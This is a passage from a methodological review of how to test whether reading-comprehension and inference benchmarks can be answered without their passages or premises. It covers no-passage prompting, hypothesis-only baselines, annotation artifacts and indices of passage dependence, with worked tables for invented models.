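Those ranges assume that the items are independent, but a model that knows about beekeeping may get all of Marta's questions right. *The Shape of Wisdom* had several questions about each subject, so it resampled the subjects at random 300 times, allowing repeats, recalculated the result each time and reported the middle 95% of the results. The same method works with passages in place of subjects.

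### Marking written answers

Marking is simple when a model picks from a list of options. When it writes its own answer, some marking rules can make its accuracy without the passage look too low. The strictest rule, exact match, accepts only the wording in the answer key, which often comes straight from the passage. A model that has read the passage can copy "two bales of straw", while a model that guesses "some straw" without reading it is marked wrong.

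*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) mostly uses a more lenient rule that accepts any response containing a correct answer. Under this rule, a model can list several guesses and get credit if one is correct, so the prompt should ask for a single short answer.

A second language model can also mark the answers. Chen and colleagues instructed theirs to rely only on the answer key and ignore its own knowledge. It was to accept differences in formatting but not a wrong currency or a missing minus sign. The rule about outside knowledge is important here because a marker that uses its own knowledge may accept a plausible guess that contradicts the passage. The marker should also not be told whether the model had the passage, and a person should check some of its decisions.

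Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a set of questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, told models to write "no answer" when they couldn't find one. The models sometimes wrote a sentence such as "I can't find an answer to this question" instead, in English or in the language of the question. A program that searches only for "no answer" would count these refusals as wrong answers.

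### When a model declines to answer

A model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Chen and colleagues gave gpt-5-mini two prompts without documents. The first was their system's normal prompt with the documents left out. It told the model to use only the documents and to say so if they didn't contain enough information. The model got 0% on all four sets of questions with this prompt. The second prompt asked it to answer from its own knowledge.

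| Questions | Told to use only the (missing) documents | Told to use its own knowledge | Full system with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG L1 (single facts from financial filings) | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG L2 (comparisons between companies) | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| KILT-HotpotQA | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| BrowseComp+ | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The second prompt shows that the model could answer most of KILT-HotpotQA without the documents. A researcher who used only the first prompt would have concluded that all four sets required the documents.

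Even the second prompt let the model reply "I don't know" instead of guessing, which may have lowered its score on LOONG L2. Questions in that set ask, for example, which of several named companies had the highest value of some figure. The lists contain up to nine companies, and picking one of nine at random succeeds 11% of the time. The model got 3 out of 50 questions right, or 6%. The sample is too small to be certain, but the model would probably have done better if it had been required to name a company. When it was given some of the documents, it got five of these questions right even though the correct company appeared nowhere in the text.

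Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Majmudar and Filatova told models to rely only on the puzzle and to answer "N/A" when it didn't contain enough information, but the models mostly answered anyway. GPT-5.4 declined only one puzzle, and it had declined the intact version too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined more often, but about as often after a random deletion as after one chosen to do damage. A refusal may therefore depend more on the model than on what is missing from the prompt.

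Requiring an answer to every item avoids most of these problems. It also makes the comparison with chance fair, since chance level is calculated for a test-taker who always guesses. Säuberli and Clematide, for example, required the model to reply with one letter. They told it that the question and one proposed answer came from an exercise about an unknown text, and asked it to judge from general knowledge alone whether the answer was more likely to be correct or incorrect.

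GPT-4 answered without the passage, but Llama 2 often replied that it was difficult to say without the text. Säuberli and Clematide instead compared the probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to the two permitted replies. These were so skewed towards "correct" that they had to set a threshold using 50 other texts. Not all developers provide access to these probabilities. Without them, a researcher can ask again, then give each remaining refusal the expected score of a random guess, such as a quarter of a point on a four-option question.

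### When "unanswerable" is the right answer

Letting a model decline to answer can also make its no-passage score too high. Wu and colleagues wanted to exclude questions that models could already answer, so they ran four OLMo models without the passages. These are fairly small models with public training data. The researchers instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" if a question was unanswerable.

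| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | BoolQ (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 3% | 54% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 52% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6% | 56% | 61% |
| OLMoE | 2% | 55% | 46% |

The models scored about ten times higher on SQuAD 2.0 than on the other SQuAD dataset, very likely because they replied "unanswerable" to all but a few questions whose answers they knew. Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap, since both datasets contain similar questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. But about half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's original development set look normal and aren't answered by the paragraph, so the correct response is "unanswerable". A model that gave this response to every question would get about 50%, and a few known facts would bring it to roughly the scores in the table.

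The mistake can do damage if a researcher uses the results to remove bad questions, because the filter would throw out many questions that depend on the passage and keep others only because the model guessed wrong. Nobody can tell that a paragraph fails to answer a question without reading it, unless the wording of the question shows this.

To find out whether the wording of a question reveals that it is unanswerable, a researcher can compare how often a model labels each kind of question "unanswerable". If it does so for 95% of both the unanswerable and the answerable questions, it can't tell them apart, but if the rates are 95% and 60%, the questions themselves contain a clue. *PeerQA* (2025), which takes its questions from peer reviews of scientific papers, reports the two kinds separately. In one run with retrieved text, a Llama 3 model correctly labelled 88% of the unanswerable questions,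 but it also labelled 75% of the answerable ones "unanswerable".

The simplest solution is to leave unanswerable questions out of the main no-passage run, remove "unanswerable" from the prompt, and test those questions separately. Multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is "the passage does not say" need the same treatment.

BoolQ probably shows the opposite effect, because its answers are all true or false and every reply of "unanswerable" is wrong. OLMo 7B's 36% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but a model that answered half of the questions and got 72% of those right would also score 36%. The highest score, 61%, isn't clear evidence of knowledge either. If 60% of the answers in a set are "true", a model can score 60% by always answering "true". The right baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer, which may be well above 50%.

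### Why one run is not a ceiling

No-passage accuracy can be well below the most that a model can get without reading, as Chen and colleagues' first prompt shows. Asadi and colleagues found that it also matters whether the prompt mentions that an image is missing. It is therefore worth trying two prompts with passages, one that states that the passage is unavailable and asks for the best guess, and another that presents the question as though nothing were unusual.

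If a model scores 30% without the passage under one prompt and 50% under another, the higher score is usually more informative, because it shows that the model could get those answers without the passage. But the best of twenty prompts will score high partly by luck. A researcher who tries many prompts should choose one using half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

Training can also raise the score. Raina and colleagues trained a model on more than 100,000 RACE++ questions without the passages, and it scored 59.1%, where chance is 25%. They expected it to do better than an ordinary model tested without the passages, because it had learned to answer without them. Testing a model that hasn't been trained this way may therefore miss patterns that a trained one would find.

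A no-passage run also can't detect knowledge that a model recalls only when given a familiar passage. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models later, edited versions of Wikipedia passages. They excluded questions that a model had answered correctly without the passage. The models still tended to do worse as the passages became less like the versions in their training data. For OLMo 2 7B on BoolQ, accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the revised passages hadn't simply become harder to understand.

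The 12.5% figure overstates the problem. Removing every true-or-false question that a model guesses correctly without the passage leaves only those it guesses wrong, and the model is likely to repeat its wrong guess whenever the passage doesn't help, which pushes its score below chance. But this doesn't explain why familiar passages helped so much more than unfamiliar ones. Some of the models' ordinary accuracy seems to have depended on having seen similar text before, and their no-passage scores didn't show this.

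### Using a model in place of a human pretest

Test publishers can use the same procedure on questions meant for people. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* reports a trial of the method on PIRLS questions and concludes that it is practical enough for test developers to use routinely when writing and reviewing questions.

Säuberli and Clematide gave the same kinds of items to people and models, with and without the text, so a model's results can be compared with those of a human pretest. GPT-4 scored higher than people in both conditions, so its score without the text overstated how easily people could guess the answers. People and GPT-4 were much closer in how much they gained from the text. On human-written items, it raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and GPT-4's by 27. For both, the text helped most on human-written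 items, less on items by GPT-4 and least on items by Llama 2. When Llama 2 took the test, the text helped most on GPT-4's items.

Agreement on individual answers was much worse. Säuberli and Clematide measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. With the text, the average kappa was 0.68 between two people and 0.72 between GPT-4 and a person. Without the text, these fell to 0.14 and 0.19. The last two figures are rough, since each person guessed the answers to only a third of the items. If people barely agree about what to guess, no model can predict an individual's guesses well. A model is therefore more useful for finding out whether a whole test is easy to guess than for predicting which questions a particular child will get right.

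A model can make items look easier to guess than they are for children, because it knows more, or harder, if it gets one item per prompt and can't use the neighbouring questions as a child can. A publisher should therefore also run the model with all the questions about each passage in the same prompt. The publisher could also ask the model to answer as a ten-year-old would, though how accurately models imitate real students is still an open question, according to Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*

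A human pretest can't replace a model run either, if the test is for models. *OKBench* (2025), which writes multiple-choice questions about recent news, had annotators guess the answers before reading the articles. They got 10% right before reading and 100% after. The 10% is lower than blind guessing would give on most multiple-choice tests, so the annotators may have declined to guess or found the distractors more plausible than the correct answer. Either way, their score doesn't show how well a model with different knowledge could guess. The researchers also ran a range of models with and without the articles, which is the more relevant test.

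### A short protocol

1. Choose the model whose score is in question and at least two others from different developers. Turn off web search, file access and memory of earlier conversations.
2. Delete the passage, along with any headline, caption or worked example that repeats its contents. Put each item in a separate prompt and keep the other settings the same as in the ordinary run.
3. Set aside items whose correct answer is "unanswerable" or "not stated", and test them separately. For the rest, work out what blind guessing and the best fixed answer would score.
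4. Write one prompt that admits the passage is missing and one that doesn't mention it. Require a single answer in both, and don't offer "I don't know".
5. Show multiple-choice items in every rotation of their options. For written answers, take about five samples per item.
6. Mark the answers by the same rules as in the ordinary run, and count refusals separately. Check at least 50 responses by hand.
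7. Include about 100 items that nobody could answer without the passage, such as the number of hives that Marta wrapped, with the key placed at random. If a model scores clearly above chance on these, look for a leak before trusting the other results.
8. Report no-passage accuracy for each model and prompt, next to full-input accuracy and chance level. Give the number of refusals and a range calculated by resampling whole passages.

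## Hypothesis-only baselines and the artifacts they find

Researchers can look for artifacts by training a classifier on part of a dataset with some of the input removed. These baselines became well known in *natural language inference*, a task in which a single sentence usually replaces the passage.

In this task, a system reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. It labels the hypothesis an entailment if it must be true given the premise, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Suppose the premise is "Frost killed four of Marta's colonies." The hypothesis "Some of Marta's bees died" is an entailment, "None of Marta's bees died" is a contradiction, and "Marta bought more bees in spring" is neutral.

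The label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. For example, "Some of Marta's bees died" is a contradiction if the premise says that every bee survived. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't do better than always guessing the most common label, unless the hypotheses themselves differ from label to label. Researchers therefore compare the classifier's score with the score from always guessing that label.

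### Building the baseline

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep and remove the rest from every training and test example. They then train a new model on the reduced training set and test it on the reduced test set. For a hypothesis-only baseline, they delete every premise and keep the labels unchanged.

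The model should be new, since one trained on both sentences might do badly on a single sentence only because it wasn't trained on that format. The test items must also be absent from the training set, or the model could succeed by memorizing their labels.

Even a simple classifier can label many hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used one that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a set of 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions, it labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9% on familiar kinds of text and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones,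 compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

More powerful classifiers did only slightly better. Feng and colleagues later got 70.1% accuracy on SNLI with BERT, a pretrained language model that takes word order into account. Most of the signal therefore seems to be in the choice of words.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

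PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For example, if a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but 90% of hypotheses containing "asleep" are, the fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.33, or about 2.7. The researchers also added 100 to every count so that a word seen three times couldn't reach the top of the list by luck.

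Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tended to add details such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", and contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". Length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words (counting punctuation), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

The classifier reached 67% by combining many weak or rare clues. Even the five words most typical of contradiction each occurred in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions.

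### How the instructions produce the clues

For each premise in SNLI, a crowd worker (a person paid to do small tasks online) wrote three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Writing "Nobody is playing football" about a photo of people playing football takes almost no thought. "The men are sleeping" is nearly as easy, and it contradicts almost any photo of people doing something. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) points out that the instructions didn't encourage workers to look for less obvious contradictions.

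The guidelines also showed workers an example. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, it gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. The entailment omits the number of dogs and uses two of the words that later turned out to predict entailment. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, which became another common sign of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. They didn't test this by giving other workers a different example, and workers might have chosen some of the same shortcuts without seeing any example.

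### Results on ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI. In the other datasets, the hypotheses mostly came from existing texts or automatic rules, and people labelled the pairs or a program derived the labels from older data.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
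|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | written by crowd workers | 34% | 69% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | written by crowd workers | 35% | 56% |
| SPR | 150,000 | converted from older data | 65% | 87% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | converted from older data | 57% | 61% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | generated, then judged by people | 57% | 63% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | science exam answers, judged by people | 60% | 67% |
| SICK | 10,000 | edited by rules, judged by people | 57% | 57% |
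| MPE | 10,000 | shortened captions, judged by people | 42% | 42% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | one adjective changed, judged by people | 85% | 85% |
| DPR | 3,400 | converted from older data | 50% | 50% |

A hypothesis-only score has to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label. The 85% on ADD-1 only matches that score, since 85% of its test pairs have the same label, so it is not evidence of artifacts. The 69% on SNLI is twice what guessing the most common label would score.

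The clues differed between datasets. In FN+, a program had made many of the false hypotheses by swapping one word for another, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 false hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly and found that only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of the correctly labelled entailed ones. The classifier had apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign that a hypothesis was false.

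Many SPR items say that someone or something was sentient or aware. The classifier could tell that "Experts were sentient" was probably true and that "The campaign was sentient" probably wasn't. It can do this with knowledge about the world rather than an artifact, but the premise is just as unnecessary. A hypothesis-only score doesn't separate world knowledge from artifacts, so somebody has to look at the items.

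The baseline failed on the four smallest datasets and succeeded on the six largest. The small datasets may contain fewer artifacts, but they also gave the classifier fewer examples to learn from. The DPR result is a good reason to suspect that the classifier was too weak. Each DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun it might refer to, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A reader who knows anything about dogs can judge that sentence without the premise, yet the classifier scored 50% on the dataset. A stronger model would probably do much better.

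Similar clues exist in fact-checking data. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts that on FEVER, a set of claims with evidence for or against them, models that saw only the claims were competitive with models that also saw the evidence.

### The same method on reading tests

Kaushik and Lipton applied the method to reading comprehension, using two partial-input baselines with easily confused names. A "question-only" model has no usable passage, as in a context-free baseline, while a "passage-only" model has the passage but not the right question.

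Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short stories and questions generated by a program from templates. On four tasks, they did as well as models that also had the right question, so the questions or their answers were predictable from the stories alone. Question-only models, which test whether the passage is necessary, scored high on only a few tasks. The most extreme was task 18, where a model got 91% without the passage and 93% with it.

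The researchers also tested models on sentences from children's books with one word missing, using the preceding 20 sentences as the passage. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the passage and 52.5% with it. For prepositions, it scored 56.9% without the passage and 55.2% with it. English grammar provides strong clues to a missing preposition, and this model evidently gained nothing from the story. On the items with missing names, a better model scored 50.6% without the passage and 74.9% with it, so the passage helped on at least some of the items.

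Two datasets were harder to answer without the passage. On questions about CNN news articles, a model scored 25.6% without the passage and 77.8% with it. The dataset replaces names with codes, which stops models from using what they know about particular people. On SQuAD, the score fell from 79.1 with the passage to 4.0 without it, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

The SQuAD result is partly due to the type of model. It could only answer by selecting words from a passage, so the researchers had to give it random words with possible answers mixed in. It also had little world knowledge, unlike the later models in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, which did much better on SQuAD without the paragraphs.

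Kaushik and Lipton recommend that every new reading dataset come with question-only and passage-only results. They worry that authors have a reason to leave these out, since a dataset may be harder to publish if its own paper shows that models can perform well with only the question or only the passage.

### Test items written by language models

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write test items. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the training premises. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

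The models repeated themselves far more than a crowd of people would. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Roughly a third of the approximately 134,000 pairs in the training set it generated were contradictions, so the phrase appeared in more than a fifth of them. Some other telltale words came from an example in the prompt's guidelines, including "couch" and "sitting", which was common in Mistral's contradictions.

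A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same shortcuts as people's, but more consistently, because a single model wrote the whole dataset and reused a few solutions. These models are old, and a newer one might vary its sentences more, but the cause would remain.

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such artifacts when they used GPT-5.2 to write pairs about Southeast Asian culture. They banned contradictions made by adding "not", hedges like "possibly" in neutral sentences, and absolutes like "always" in sentences that weren't entailed. The hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words. A pilot showed that some frequent words still predicted the label, so they banned those too. They then rejected every pair that either of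 two automatic classifiers labelled correctly, which left only 2% of the first batch.

That survival rate doesn't mean that 98% of the pairs had artifacts, because a classifier can also be right by using the meaning of both sentences or by luck. The surviving pairs may have artifacts too. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing all the contradictions containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Training and testing a new hypothesis-only classifier on the finished data would show whether the filtering had created artifacts like this.

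### Training models to discount the clues

Some researchers change how models learn rather than the data itself. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, then used its confidence to weight each example when training the main model. The weight is one divided by the confidence raised to the power 1.5, rescaled so that the average is one. Pairs that the classifier labels with high confidence, such as those whose hypothesis begins with "Nobody", therefore count for less than pairs it labels with low confidence.

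The main model's accuracy was 89.1%, barely below the 89.3% it reached with ordinary training. Its agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, which Mathew takes as evidence that the main model relied less on artifacts.

This is weak evidence, because lower agreement with the classifier is not always better. A model that labelled everything correctly would still agree with the classifier whenever the classifier was right. Mathew's paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. On 150 difficult pairs with negation and shared words, the new model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The idea is sensible, but such a small difference, from one small model, doesn't establish that it works.

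### What training adds to prompting

Over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, have the answer "2". A model that has never seen the benchmark has no information favoring 2 over 3, so testing it without the passage, using an ordinary prompt, won't reveal the pattern. A model trained on some of the questions will quickly learn it. CV-Bench, which asks which of two objects in a picture is closer, has similar patterns. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while bookcases were the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned them.

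Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much difference this makes. Many benchmarks have no training set, so the researchers split the test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this so that each part was used for testing once. The model never saw the pictures or videos. They compared its scores with those of the same model before training.

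| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, the model scored almost the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and both scores were close to chance. Training raised its score by 5 points on MMStar and by 14 on those VSI-Bench questions. A researcher who had only prompted the model would have judged the two sets of questions equally sound.

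Training can't replace prompting, however. It added nothing on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o presumably used its knowledge, which a smaller model can't acquire from a few hundred examples. A strong prompted model is better at finding questions that knowledge can answer, while a trained model is better at finding patterns across the dataset. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model for chest X-ray questions shows how well a small model can do with those patterns.

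The gain from training can include things other than artifacts, such as a model learning to stop refusing. On CV-Bench, the gain rises from 13 to 18 points if the untrained model's non-answers count as wrong. Anyone who repeats the procedure on reading questions should also keep all questions about a passage in the same part. Otherwise the model could learn facts about Marta's hives from one question and use them on another.

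The procedure is cheap. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

If a trained baseline scores no better than chance, it's tempting to conclude that the dataset has no artifacts. Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show why this is wrong. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and made the combination determine the label:

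| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so knowing only that the premise has A, or only that the hypothesis has B, gives no information about the label. Hypothesis-only and premise-only baselines therefore can't use the code. A model that sees both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding either sentence.

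No real dataset is this bad, but SNLI has milder versions of the problem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun in the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of those items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". Captions that mention a camera often describe someone smiling at it, so "contradiction" is a good guess. A model that sees only the word "camera" hasn't read the premise, although the word could be called weak evidence rather than an artifact, since people do smile for photos.

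Gururangan and colleagues also found a clue that can be seen only by comparing the two sentences. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A program that counts shared words could exploit this, but a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it. Similarly, the correct answer to a reading test question may repeat a phrase from the passage while the wrong answers don't. Such a question can pass every no-passage check and still be answerable without understanding the passage.

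### What a successful baseline leaves open

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well without the premise, but not that a model given both sentences actually ignores the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that leading models relied heavily on artifacts. They divided each test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. The drop fits their conclusion, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored zero on the hard items, so this one must have used something else too, most likely the premise.

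Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose items that simple models had labelled correctly, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise to change the right answer. In one item, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox through a green field, and in the new one, it carries her across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep answering "contradiction".

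Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits to SNLI items and tested a model trained on the original dataset with both sentences. For five of the six kinds of change, it gave the new correct answer between 76% and 90% of the time. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so only 42% of the time. They also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a new piece of information makes a statement more or less likely, and the model got about 75% of those right. They conclude that a strong baseline is a warning sign but not conclusive. I agree, but the second half of their title is too strong. The model scored 91% on ordinary SNLI items and averaged 73% on the edited ones, so artifacts may still have misled it fairly often.

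How much a model uses the premise varies with the model and the dataset it was trained on. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other item, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. They counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, an inference dataset with few artifacts, did so at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new premise didn't support.

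Adding mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data raised one MultiNLI model's score on such pairs from 71.5% to 99.7% without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The model still may not have learned to read premises carefully, because random pairs share few words and a model can pass this test by detecting the low overlap.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studies a different task, suggests that it matters whether a model has learned from the flawed data. It examined a benchmark in which a model reads a log of an AI agent's actions and has to find the step where the agent went wrong, which should require comparing steps. The benchmark's creators had inserted the errors themselves, and in 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the written reasoning stopped right after the error. A simple classifier that read each step separately found all 311 errors from their wording.

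GPT-4.1, which hadn't been trained on the benchmark's labels, found 58.8% of the errors. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and these found almost all of the errors. The researchers then added plausible reasoning after each error, so that the reasoning no longer ended at the error. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and another model that hadn't been trained on the labels lost at most 9.

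A hypothesis-only baseline that scores well is most worrying when the model under test has learned from items written by the same people. A few examples in the prompt may be enough. In Elazar and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, GPT-3 abandoned its unsupported answers 93% of the time with no examples, but only 62% of the time with three sets of them, even though its ordinary accuracy had improved. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 might also have memorised the dataset. Either way, anyone reporting benchmark results should state whether the model has had training data or worked examples from the same source, because the same artifact can be harmless for one model and account for most of another's score.

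## Calculating how much a score depends on the passage

Running a model with and without the passage gives two accuracies. Researchers can compare them in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models appears to gain more from reading the passage.

Take an invented model, A, that answers the same 1,000 four-option items in both conditions.

| | Right without the passage | Wrong without the passage | Total |
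|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage | 490 | 330 | 820 |
| Wrong with the passage | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

A's full-input accuracy is 82% and its no-passage accuracy is 55%. In the formulas below, *full* and *none* stand for these two accuracies, written as proportions.

### The indices that reading researchers used

In 1972 Pyrczak proposed comparing no-passage accuracy with chance:

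Pyrczak's index = chance − none

For A, the index is 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30. Zero means test-takers did as well as blind guessing, and a negative value means they did better. A clearly positive value means they did worse, which can happen when a distractor is more plausible than the key. A publisher can calculate the index without giving anyone the complete test.

Tuinman objected that it leaves out how people do when they have the passage. Suppose an item is so hard that only 25% of pupils get it right in either condition. Pyrczak's index is zero, the value for an item that nobody can guess, but the passage hasn't helped anyone. As Liang recounts, Tuinman proposed a different formula in 1973–74:

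Tuinman's index = 1 − none / full

For A this is 1 − 0.55/0.82 = 0.33. The index is 0 when the passage makes no difference and 1 when nobody can answer without it. Most later studies that calculated an index of passage dependence used this one. The two weakest items in Connor and Read's study of the Michigan test scored 0.28 and 0.31, so 0.33 would be a low average for a whole test.

Tuinman's index has its own problem with multiple-choice items. A low score can mean that an item is hard rather than that it can be answered without the passage. Guessers get about a quarter of four-option items right, so an item scores only 0.75 even if every reader answers it correctly and everyone without the passage has to guess. If only half of the readers answer correctly, the score falls to 0.50, although people without the passage can still only guess.

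The choice of index has made little difference to which items researchers identify as the worst. Connor and Read calculated both indices for 20 items and found a correlation of 0.95. Hastings found that these two indices, Hanna and Oaster's context dependence index, and one of his own all ranked items alike. He mostly used Pyrczak's, the simplest.

This agreement probably arises because the items on one test usually have the same number of options, and differences in how guessable the items are strongly affect every index. It doesn't extend to comparisons between models, which can differ greatly in accuracy both with and without the passage.

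Rating a single item also requires results from many people or models, or at least repeated attempts by one model. If one model answers once with the passage and once without it, Tuinman's index can only be 0 or 1 when the model got the item right with the passage. When the model got it wrong with the passage, the index can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero.

### Points gained, shares and room for improvement

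The simplest measure for a whole test is the difference, full − none. The passage raises A's accuracy by 27 percentage points. Because A answered the same items twice, the margin of error depends only on the items whose result changed:

margin = 1.96 × √(330 + 60 − (330 − 60)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.035

The 95% interval is therefore 27 points plus or minus about 3.5. Someone with only the two totals who treated them as coming from separate sets of items would get a margin of 3.9. Both calculations assume that items are independent, so if several items share a passage, resampling whole passages is safer.

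For their tests without images, Asadi and colleagues use a ratio:

mirage score = none / full

The mirage score is 1 minus Tuinman's index, so A's is 0.67. They average it over several models to rate a benchmark, and over several benchmarks to rate a model. They interpret a benchmark's average as the extent to which models can answer its questions without the images. They conclude from high averages that most questions in such benchmarks can be answered from the text.

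The mirage score includes lucky guesses, so it doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Imagine a yes/no benchmark on which every question requires the image. A model sees the answer in 70% of the images and guesses on the rest, so it gets 85% right with the images and 50% without them. Its mirage score is 0.59, although it can't answer any question from the text alone. With four options per question, the same model would get 77.5% and 25%, for a mirage score of 0.32. Mirage scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of options.

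A researcher can correct both accuracies for guessing before dividing them:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A's accuracies become 76% and 40%, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.53. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, so a model that can only rule out two options gets some credit for knowledge.

Another measure compares the improvement with the most that a model could have improved:

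gain over room = (full − none) / (1 − none)

Model A missed 45% of the items without the passage and improved by 27 points with it, so the ratio of its gain to its room for improvement is 0.27/0.45 = 0.60. Correcting for guessing doesn't change this ratio, because the correction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. In the image example, the ratio is 0.70 whether the questions have two options or four, which equals how often the model saw the answer.

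Now add two more invented models. B gets 78% with the passage and 40% without it, and C gets 95% and 80%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input accuracy | 82% | 78% | 95% |
| No-passage accuracy | 55% | 40% | 80% |
| Pyrczak's index | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Difference | 27 points | 38 points | 15 points |
| Tuinman's index | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Mirage score | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
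| Gain over room | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

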